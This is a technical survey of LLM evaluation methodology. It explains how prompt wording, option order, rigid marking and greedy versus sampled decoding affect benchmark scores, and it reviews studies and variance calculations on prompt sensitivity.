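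An evaluator should still check that a deterministic mode works with the model being tested. In *Batch-invariance*, written for a university seminar, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's mode on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant. They didn't test the model on which the mode's developers had claimed success, and vLLM has changed since then. A simple check is to send the same prompt alone and in batches of several sizes, then compare the resulting texts.

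### Whether identical answers are worth having

Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single repeatable text does not show that range. They would prefer reruns to give similar proportions of right and wrong answers, even if the individual texts differ. They accept that exact repetition is very useful for debugging and some scientific audits.

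Didenko and colleagues describe a related objection by the researcher Evan Miller, who argues that setting the temperature to 0 can change what a benchmark score measures. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, it raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

Those figures would arise if the model's probability of answering correctly were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. Sampling would then score 2/3 on average, the mean of those probabilities. Greedy decoding would get a question right whenever the correct answer had a probability above 1/2, which would be true of three quarters of the questions. With exact arithmetic, the greedy score would be the same on every rerun, but it would still be 8 points higher than the model's average chance of answering correctly.

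## What prompt sensitivity is and how it is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers or score when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. A greedy decoding score can change this way even if it is identical on every rerun of the same prompt. Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported gaps of tens of points between equivalent prompts. Rigid grading caused part of those gaps, but individual answers still change fairly often when people grade them by hand.

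### Which changes keep the meaning

In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) call the relevant prompt changes "intent-preserving". A practical test is whether a careful reader would accept the same responses to the original and changed prompts, apart from differences in option labels. To measure sensitivity, an evaluator varies the prompt in these ways and keeps the model, decoding rule, token limit and scoring fixed.

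Format changes are the easiest to check. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) define them with a small grammar. A prompt format consists of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separators after them, and the spacing between fields. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same labels in the same structure, even if they differ in separators, spacing, capitalization or list numbering, such as A and B instead of I and II. The words stay the same, so the meaning can hardly change.

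Paraphrases are harder, because someone has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite task instructions, then checked the results by hand and accepted 90% of the paraphrases for one benchmark and 84% for another. Some of their pairs are still debatable. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 81% when asked to create a "word" without a given letter and 42% when asked for a "term", but a term can be several words long, so the two requests aren't quite the same.

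Prompts can also differ in instruction style, meaning how they tell the model to work or reply. The definition of prompt sensitivity is hard to apply to some of these differences.

Adding "Let's think step by step" doesn't change the question or the correct answer, but it asks for a different response, since a bare "42" no longer satisfies the prompt. The model can also write out intermediate results before it answers, which can raise its accuracy for reasons unrelated to wording. By the test above, adding the instruction changes the task. Evaluators often include it among their prompt variants anyway. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models with ten prompts per benchmark, only some of which included a step-by-step instruction, so its results mix changes of wording with changes of task.

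Changing the answer format can have the same effect. One of the ten prompts for MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, began "You must reply with only a single letter". This prompt sharply lowered every model's accuracy, and including it widened the gap between Llama-3.1 70B's best and worst prompts from 4.7 points to 13.5. Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their further analysis, which seems right, since the prompt stops models from writing out their reasoning and the other prompts allow it.

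Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question keeps its meaning, unless an option refers to another one ("both A and B"). The correct letter can change, so an evaluator has to compare the content of the chosen options instead of their letters. Nalbandyan and colleagues put the correct answer in each position in turn. Depending on the position, Llama-3.1 405B scored between 70.5% and 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Nemo 12B scored between 35.9% and 65.1% on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT.

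An evaluator who never reorders the answer options can miss a serious flaw in a benchmark. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that the correct answer was A in all 500 questions of their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A program that always answered A would have scored 100% on that version and 23.8% after they shuffled the options.

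Changing a name or a number makes a new question rather than rewording the original, even if the two are equally hard. A model that solves one version and fails the other may just have made an arithmetic mistake.

### Measures of the total score

Suppose a model has accuracy $A_i$ under prompt $i$, for $n$ equivalent prompts with mean accuracy $\bar{A}$. The two usual measures are the range, which Sclar and colleagues call the spread, and the standard deviation:

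$$\text{range} = \max_i A_i - \min_i A_i, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-\bar{A})^2}$$

If five prompts give accuracies of 60, 68, 70, 71 and 71, the range is 11 points and the standard deviation is 4.1. Without the first prompt, the range falls to 3 points and the standard deviation to 1.2.

The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding prompts can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of their tasks. Ranges from two papers are therefore comparable only if they are based on similar numbers of prompts. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow as prompts are added, but it can be small even when one prompt scores very badly.

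To see whether the choice of prompt changes which model looks best, researchers compare rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's $W$. For $m$ prompts that each rank $n$ models, it is

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{k}(T_k-\bar{T})^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

where $T_k$ is the sum of model $k$'s ranks over all the prompts, $\bar{T}$ is the average of those sums, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest value that $S$ can take. If every prompt gives the same ranking, the sums are far apart and $W$ is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are close together and $W$ is near 0.

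### Answers that change while the score stays the same

All these measures start from total scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. In this invented example, a model answers five multiple-choice questions under three wordings:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | |
| Wording 1 | B | D | A | B | C | 60% |
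| Wording 2 | B | D | C | C | D | 60% |
| Wording 3 | B | A | A | C | B | 60% |

The range and the standard deviation are both zero, yet the answer changes on four of the five questions. On three of them, it changes between right and wrong. On question 5, the model gives a different wrong answer each time.

The simplest measure of this is the share of questions whose answer, or whose correctness, is not the same under every wording. Like the range, it can only grow as an evaluator adds wordings. Nalbandyan and colleagues instead use the consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers that agree:

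$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[a_{q,i}=a_{q,j}]$$

Here $a_{q,i}$ is the answer to question $q$ under prompt $i$, and the last term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. In the example, all three pairs agree on question 1, one of the three pairs agrees on each of questions 2, 3 and 4, and none agrees on question 5. The average agreement is 40%.

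A third measure finds the difference between the scores under the best and worst wordings for each question, then averages these differences. In the example, the model gets four questions right under at least one wording but only one right under all of them, so the gap is 60 points even though the three total scores are identical.

A model's accuracy can vary little across prompts even when many of its answers change. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, Mistral Large scored between 69.7% and 72.0% across ten prompts. But its answers to the same problem under two different prompts agreed only 69.7% of the time, and it gave the same answer under at least eight of the ten prompts on just 60% of the problems.

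Changes cancel out because a wording that helps on one question often hurts on another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that a single template was rarely best or worst for every example. On average, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples.

### Comparing rewording with a new seed

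Changed answers don't prove that wording matters, since sampling changes answers too. An evaluator can check by running one fixed prompt with several seeds and dividing the two spreads:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{spread across prompts}}{\text{spread across seeds}}$$

If both sets contain the same number of sampled runs, a ratio near 1 means that rewording moves the score no more than a new seed does. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the spread across seeds is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

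Nalbandyan and colleagues also ran one prompt with five seeds at temperature 0.7. They call this their "non-greedy" test, which suggests that the prompt test used greedy decoding. These are the results on MATH for six of their models. The ratios come from dividing the published ranges:

| Model | Range over 10 prompts (points) | Range over 5 seeds (points) | Ratio | Agreeing pairs, prompts (%) | Agreeing pairs, seeds (%) |
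|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 58.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 36.9 | 33.7 |

The range of scores across ten runs would be about 1.3 times the range across five even if wording had no effect, so the ratios for the last two models are little evidence of prompt sensitivity. The scores of the two large Llama models clearly depend on the prompt.

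The last two columns show that, for every model except Qwen-2 7B, a new prompt changed about as many individual answers as a new seed did. Changes from a new seed mostly cancel out in the total, but some prompts lower it by producing more losses than gains.

On multiple-choice questions, a model's answers can vary much more across prompts than across seeds. On MMLU-Pro, 92.5% of Qwen-2 7B's answer pairs agreed across seeds, but only 49.1% agreed across prompts. An evaluator who varied only the seed would have concluded that the model was very stable.

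### The studies that established the problem

Sclar and colleagues measured how much formatting alone changed accuracy. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt, and tried ten random formats per task. The median range between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In one task, identifying the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In a wider search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median range of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

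No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance.

For the open models, most of these results involved no decoding rule. Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the valid answers and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, which resembles greedy decoding restricted to those answers. When they instead had the models generate text and checked whether it began with the right answer, the ranges were larger, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. Many of the failures with generated text were responses that matched none of the valid answers.

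Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased instructions rather than changing their punctuation. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, 25 of which had around 200 checked paraphrases each. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in one set of instructions lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Rankings changed as well. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Kendall's $W$ exceeded 0.85 on only two of the 25 tasks, and on 15 tasks, switching from one paraphrase to another could reverse the order of most pairs of models. Each score came from 100 examples, so chance must have contributed to the most extreme cases. But on 21 of the 25 tasks, a statistical test found differences between paraphrases that chance alone would rarely produce.

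Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that how to summarize a model's scores across prompts depends on the purpose. Someone building a single application can search for the best prompt, while a model's developer should report the average over many. The best and average scores can differ widely, as on a rhyming task where Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 17% on average.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) reworded whole user requests instead of reusable instructions. They took requests from a short version of AlpacaEval, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then judged each model's response against its own response. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 54.86% with the best wordings and 9.38% with the worst, a gap of 45.48 points.

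This gap is a difference in win rate, not accuracy. Cao and colleagues chose the best and worst wording separately for each request, so no single style of prompt would produce either the best or the worst win rate. The gap also grows with the number of wordings per request, from an average of 16.3 points with two to 33.6 with five and 45.5 with all eleven. If the responses were sampled, part of the gap may come from sampling rather than wording, because eleven answers to one unchanged request would also have a best and a worst.

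The worst wording was very hard to predict. It differed from model to model, and when Llama-2-70B-chat was asked to choose between the best and worst wording of a request, it picked the better one only 59% of the time. Larger model size didn't reduce the variation, since the standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

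Neither Mizrahi and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues name a decoding rule where they describe their experimental setup. Their results show that prompt wording had an effect, but can't show whether greedy decoding made that effect larger or smaller.

### How much comes from rigid marking

If a new wording leads a model to write "the answer is the second option" instead of "B", a strict scoring script may mark a correct answer wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity came from such scoring errors. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, always using greedy decoding, and scored the answers first by the usual automatic rules and then with a second language model as judge.

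On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates under the usual rules. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. Rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The last column comes from a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test:

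| Test | Rank correlation, automatic rules | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |

(The correlations cover four open models on the first three tests and all seven models on MATH.)

On MATH, where the automatic rules used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, the judge made no difference. On the multiple-choice tests, the usual method compared the probabilities of the options without generating any text, whereas the judge read full responses. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the models write an answer rather than from more tolerant marking.

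The objection is strong against the largest gaps in total scores, and it applies directly to Sclar and colleagues, who relied on option probabilities and prefix matching, and to Mizrahi and colleagues, who required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks. It is weaker on individual answers. Hua and colleagues take the human marks as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but in those marks, correctness changed with the template on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 32% of the MATH problems. Strict marking can't have caused any of these changes, though numerical noise may have caused some, and fifty questions give only a rough estimate.

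The ranking of the four open models on GPQA-Diamond also stayed unstable, with a correlation of 0.50. Hua and colleagues' main figure for this test is 0.90, but it includes three hosted models, which are presumably stronger than the open ones and so easy to rank above them under almost any template.

Marking problems still occur with newer models. When Manik and Wang tested seven open reasoning models, some of Phi-4-Reasoning's apparent failures on GSM8K and MATH were responses from which the script could not extract a final answer. Whether these responses should count as failures depends on the purpose of the test. They are weak evidence of poor mathematical ability, but a program that needs the answer would still fail.

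### How current models do

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail simple questions, but they are less reliable across several versions of the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every prompt six times.

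If $c$ of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A prompt with five correct answers out of six has an accuracy of 83% but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family multiplies this value over its four prompts, so it requires 16 correct answers out of 16. These are the results in percent for the five best models. The last column is the family score that a model would get if the four prompts had nothing to do with each other, calculated by raising its pass^4 to the fourth power:

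| Model | One try | Four repeats of one prompt | All 16 in a family | Four unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 77.4 |

The five models average 97% on one try and 86% on whole families. This drop combines the effects of repeating a prompt and changing it. Repetition alone lowers the average to 95.5%, so most of the drop comes from requiring success on four different prompts.

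The drop shows that failing one prompt barely predicts failing the others in its family, not that the variants are harder than the originals. Kelly and colleagues found the two similarly difficult. If a model either had a skill or lacked it, it would tend to pass or fail a whole family together, and the family score would be close to the score for four repeats. The family score is actually only 2 to 3 points above the figure for unrelated prompts.

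Wording is only one possible reason why a model's results differ between variants of a question. Some variants rename things or reorder clauses, but others change the layout or details of a picture, which may also change the correct answer. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but seldom failed on the other three prompts, which suggests that this variant was a harder question. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

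Rigid marking explains very few of the failures. A language model marked the answers, and when Kelly and colleagues had a different model review those marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. The selection of prompts matters more, because they kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it. The scores therefore probably understate how consistent these models are on ordinary easy questions.

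All 18 models ran with their providers' default decoding settings, so the test offers no comparison with greedy decoding.

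## Why a deterministic rule still responds to wording

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so its answer changes whenever a new wording changes which token that is. Removing random draws can make the effect of wording larger. When two answers are nearly tied, a small shift in probability moves sampled accuracy by a few points but can turn a right greedy answer into a wrong one. The same shift leaves the greedy answer unchanged when one answer is well ahead.

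### The argument and its false step

The argument that greedy decoding removes prompt sensitivity has three steps:

1. Greedy decoding removes random draws.
2. Score differences between equivalent prompts come from random draws.
3. Therefore greedy decoding removes those differences.

The model computes its logits from the prompt, so a new wording changes the probabilities before any decoding rule acts on them. A deterministic rule eliminates random draws, which usually cause some of the difference between two sampled scores, but the effect of wording on the probabilities remains.

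The effect appears even without a decoding rule. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores science questions by the probabilities of the answer options, as Sclar and colleagues did, and rewording the options still made some choices flip, in both directions. In one English question, the correct answer "mutualism" had originally beaten "parasite-host" partly because it was the shorter and commoner phrase. (Rewording an option changes the very text whose probability the evaluator measures, so this is a more direct effect than rewording an instruction.)

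A strong hosted model can also be sensitive to wording at temperature 0. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 on six multiple-choice tests, altering the prompts without changing the correct answers. The most harmful word-level change, such as adding typos or splitting words, lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points per test. The most harmful paraphrase lowered them by only 0.4 points, which is small enough to be numerical noise.

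### How rewording changes the probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied what happens inside the network before decoding begins. The network represents the prompt as a list of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. Liu and Chu treat the log-probability of the next token as a function of the hidden state at a given layer. Suppose two equivalent prompts have hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. A straight-line approximation gives

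$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log p$ measures how quickly the log-probability of token $y$ changes as each number in the hidden state changes. An inner product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so, approximately,

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

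If the network brought equivalent prompts close together, $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$ would be small and the wording could hardly affect the next token.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, on ARC-Challenge, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison instead moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together over the first three of its four stages.

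These measurements are weaker evidence than they may seem. The change in log-probability is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a bound that rises from layer to layer is becoming less informative and doesn't show that the change is growing. The distances in the two kinds of network also aren't comparable. Liu and Chu scaled every vector in the image classifier to length 1, which limits any distance to 2. A distance of 70 in the language model means they didn't scale its vectors this way, so some of the growth may come from hidden states getting longer.

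Their steering test is more direct. They ran a prompt through the network up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. They then compared the log-probability of the correct answer with what the second prompt gave on its own. These are the average differences for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, with the factor by which each one multiplies or divides a probability:

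| Where they replaced the hidden state | Difference in log-probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The differences shrank in every model and dataset tested, and shrank more when the replacement was made at a later layer. The larger drop is unsurprising, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the rest of the original prompt can bring the difference back. But the test shows that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, which are computed without any random draw or decoding rule.

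The size of the effect is less certain. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and some dated from the time of GPT-2. Liu and Chu tracked only one target token at a time, normally the letter of the correct option, whose probability can change a lot without changing the answer. This is likely with their 12 templates, because four end with "Answer:", three end by asking for a letter, and five stop right after the last option. After those five, a model may well begin with a word such as "The", which would make all the letters less probable even if their ranking stayed the same.

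Liu and Chu also found that in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. The template largely determines what kind of token comes next, so the same difference between templates may explain this result, which they call counterintuitive.

### When the top token changes

Greedy decoding responds only to changes in which token comes first. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* gives the exact condition for rounding errors, and the same algebra holds for any change in the logits. Let $a$ be the top token under the old wording, and let $\delta_v$ be the change that the new wording makes to the logit of token $v$. Greedy decoding drops $a$ if and only if some other token $b$ satisfies

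$$\delta_b - \delta_a > z_a - z_b$$

For $b$ to overtake $a$, the new wording must raise $b$'s logit relative to $a$'s by more than the original gap between them. If $a$ has a logit of 2 and $b$ has a logit of 1, the gap is 1. Lowering $a$'s logit by 0.3 and raising $b$'s by 0.6 gives $b$ a relative gain of 0.9, so $a$ stays on top. If $b$'s logit rises by 0.8 instead, the relative gain is 1.1 and $b$ overtakes $a$.

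If two tokens have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, their logits differ by 0.08. Rounding can reverse a gap that small, as earlier examples showed, but wording can reverse much larger ones. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports a typical rounding change of about 0.026 per logit. Liu and Chu's average of 2.49 is nearly a hundred times as large, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different models and measure slightly different things.

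Burkert and colleagues argue for temperature 0 because the remaining variation is limited to the few items where the model's top two options are nearly tied, while sampling can give a different answer wherever the top option's probability is below 1. This fairly describes reruns of one prompt, but when the prompt itself changes, even an option that was well ahead can lose its lead.

In a long solution, a new wording can change the top token at any of thousands of steps, though many of these changes are as harmless as those from rounding. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) traces how far a small change spreads. The experiment erased the stored record of a single prompt word while Qwen-3.5-4B solved GSM8K problems, then compared each response with the original one:

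| What changed | Share of the altered responses (%) |
|---|---|
| First difference was an ordinary word | 54.7 |
| First difference was a number, logical term or name | 45.3 |
| Reasoning changed in substance, according to a model acting as judge | 29.4 |
| Final answer changed | 23.0 |
| Final answer changed from wrong to right | 13.5 |
| Final answer changed from right to wrong | 4.6 |

The remaining 4.9% went from one wrong answer to another. These figures don't estimate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the method erased a word instead of paraphrasing and kept it erased throughout the response. The method was also meant to raise accuracy, which may be why improvements outnumber losses. The experiment does show how much erasing one word can change the results, even when the paper classes that word as inert.

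### Where the variance goes

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, makes the effect of greedy decoding precise. Let $S$ be the score from one run with a randomly chosen prompt $P$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid P)\big]$$

The first term is the variance across prompts of accuracy averaged over all possible random draws. The second is the sampling variance within a prompt, averaged over prompts. In effect, the mistaken premise is that the first term is zero.

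Greedy decoding does remove the second term (rounding aside). But it also replaces the first, because each prompt now has a greedy score $G(P)$ instead of a mean accuracy:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_{\text{greedy}}) = \operatorname{Var}_P\big(G(P)\big)$$

Under greedy decoding, the variation caused by prompt wording may be larger or smaller than the sampling variance that greedy decoding removes. Mean accuracy under sampling changes gradually as the token probabilities shift, whereas a greedy answer stays the same until the top token changes, and then switches abruptly.

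Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first token determines which one the model gives. The right token has probability 0.52 under prompt A and 0.48 under prompt B. Switching from A to B lowers expected accuracy on the question by 4 points with sampling but by 100 points with greedy decoding, because the greedy answer changes from always right to always wrong.

Now take another question on which the right token has probability 0.80 under A and 0.70 under B. Here sampled accuracy falls by 10 points and greedy accuracy stays at 100%. If an evaluator picks A or B with equal chance, the variances are:

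| Question and decoding rule | Across prompts | Sampling, within a prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, one sampled answer | 0.0004 | 0.2496 | 0.25 |
| Near-tie, greedy | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clear favourite, one sampled answer | 0.0025 | 0.1850 | 0.1875 |
| Clear favourite, greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the near-tie, greedy decoding leaves the total variance unchanged, but all of it now comes from differences between prompts. The total is unchanged because a mark can only be 1 or 0, so its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average accuracy over both prompts, and both rules average 50% on the near-tie. On the clear favourite, greedy decoding removes the variance only because it raises the average from 75% to 100%. If a wrong answer were the clear favourite, greedy decoding would be just as stable but score 0%.

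Changes in wording can also shift the score on a whole test. Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions, like AIME 2024, and six are near-ties that greedy decoding gets right or wrong with equal chance, independently for each question and prompt. On each near-tie, the difference between two prompts' scores is +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1/2. Over six questions the variance is 3, so the standard deviation is 1.7 questions, or 5.8 percentage points. The prompts' scores differ by at least two questions 39% of the time, although neither prompt is better.

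To compare this with sampling, let the right answer's probability on each near-tie be 0.52 or 0.48, again independently and with equal chance, and let it be 0.80 or 0.70 on each of the other 24 questions. The standard deviation of the difference between two prompts' scores, in points, is then:

| Decoding rule | From the 6 near-ties | From the 24 clear favourites | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer per question | 5.8 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
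| Greedy decoding | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Average of 64 sampled answers | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Average of unlimited samples | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Greedy decoding halves the variation an evaluator would get by sampling one answer per question. But averaging many samples reduces it much further, because the model's underlying accuracy hardly differs between the prompts.

These figures are for shifts that are unrelated from one question to the next, so that gains and losses partly cancel. A template could also lower the probability of the right answer in all six near-ties. If each fell from 0.52 to 0.48, the greedy score would drop by six questions, or 20 points, and the sampled average by 0.8 points. On a test without near-ties, the greedy score would be the same under every wording that left the most probable answers unchanged.

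### Miller's warning about temperature

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) similarly treats a benchmark's questions as a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, so a score varies with the choice of questions as well as with random draws. Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, and supports this with two invented true-or-false tests.

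In Miller's first example, the probability of a right answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The second is the test described earlier, with probabilities between 1/3 and 1. Temperature 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1:

| | Evenly from 0 to 1 | Evenly from 1/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, temperature 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Mean score, temperature 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
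| Variance across questions, temperature 1 | 1/12 | 1/27 |
| Variance across questions, temperature 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Sampling variance, temperature 1 | 1/6 | 5/27 |
| Total for one sampled answer, temperature 1 | 1/4 | 2/9 |

(Didenko and colleagues combine the two tests into one, pairing the change in variance from the first with the change in mean from the second.)

In the first test, temperature 0 triples the variance across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer is 1/4 either way, because sampling adds 1/6 from random draws. Averaging more samples per question removes that 1/6, but resampling at temperature 0 doesn't reduce the 1/4. In the second test, temperature 0 increases the variance across questions about fivefold and also shifts the mean.

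Miller's examples depend on having some questions with a probability of a correct answer above 1/2 and others below it. If every question's probability were between 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 80%, temperature 0 would cut the variance to zero but raise the mean score to 100%. This supports Miller's other complaint, that lowering the temperature can reduce variance by biasing the estimate.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same trade-off in real data. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Most of the noise came from random draws at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was similar. Wang notes that chain-of-thought answers may be an exception at low temperatures. Neither temperature was 0, so the result supports the direction of Miller's argument but not the exact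 sizes in the examples.

Miller's first example also applies to wording if prompts take the place of questions. If a question's chance of a right answer were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across equivalent prompts, greedy decoding would triple the variance between prompts. Testing more prompts would average out that variation but would not remove a shift in the mean. Messing (2026) draws this distinction in general terms in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Prompts, questions and repeated runs are samples from a larger set, so their effects shrink as an evaluator adds more of them, whereas temperature is a fixed choice whose effect remains however many prompts the evaluator tries.

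For single-token answers, Miller recommends recording the probability of the correct token instead of generating an answer. In the near-tie example, the evaluator would record 0.52 and 0.48. Like greedy decoding, this removes the sampling noise, but it doesn't turn a 4-point difference into a 100-point one. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and doesn't work for answers that follow a chain of thought. For those, Miller recommends averaging several sampled answers at the original temperature.

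### A greedy rule that penalises sensitive answers

Since ordinary greedy decoding ignores how easily its choice might change, one could try to build that information into the rule. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, did this with what they call sensitivity-aware decoding:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \big[\alpha\, P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\, s\big]$$

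Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for input $x$, and $s$ measures how much the logits vary when the input changes slightly. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the penalty, and $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary greedy decoding. (The formula writes $s$ without reference to $y$, but a penalty that was the same for every output couldn't change the choice, so it presumably differs between outputs.)

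Suppose the label "yes" has probability 0.52 and variance 0.10, and "no" has probability 0.48 and variance 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "yes" scores 0.26 − 0.05 = 0.21 and "no" scores 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23, so the rule picks "no". With $\alpha = 0.9$, the variance penalty is too small to change the ranking, so the rule picks "yes".

Lu and colleagues had reason to expect this to raise accuracy, because higher sensitivity went with lower accuracy across their models and prompts, with a correlation of −0.88 when they used top-k sampling. They also suggest that questions are sensitive when the labels have similar probabilities, which fits the near-tie examples above.

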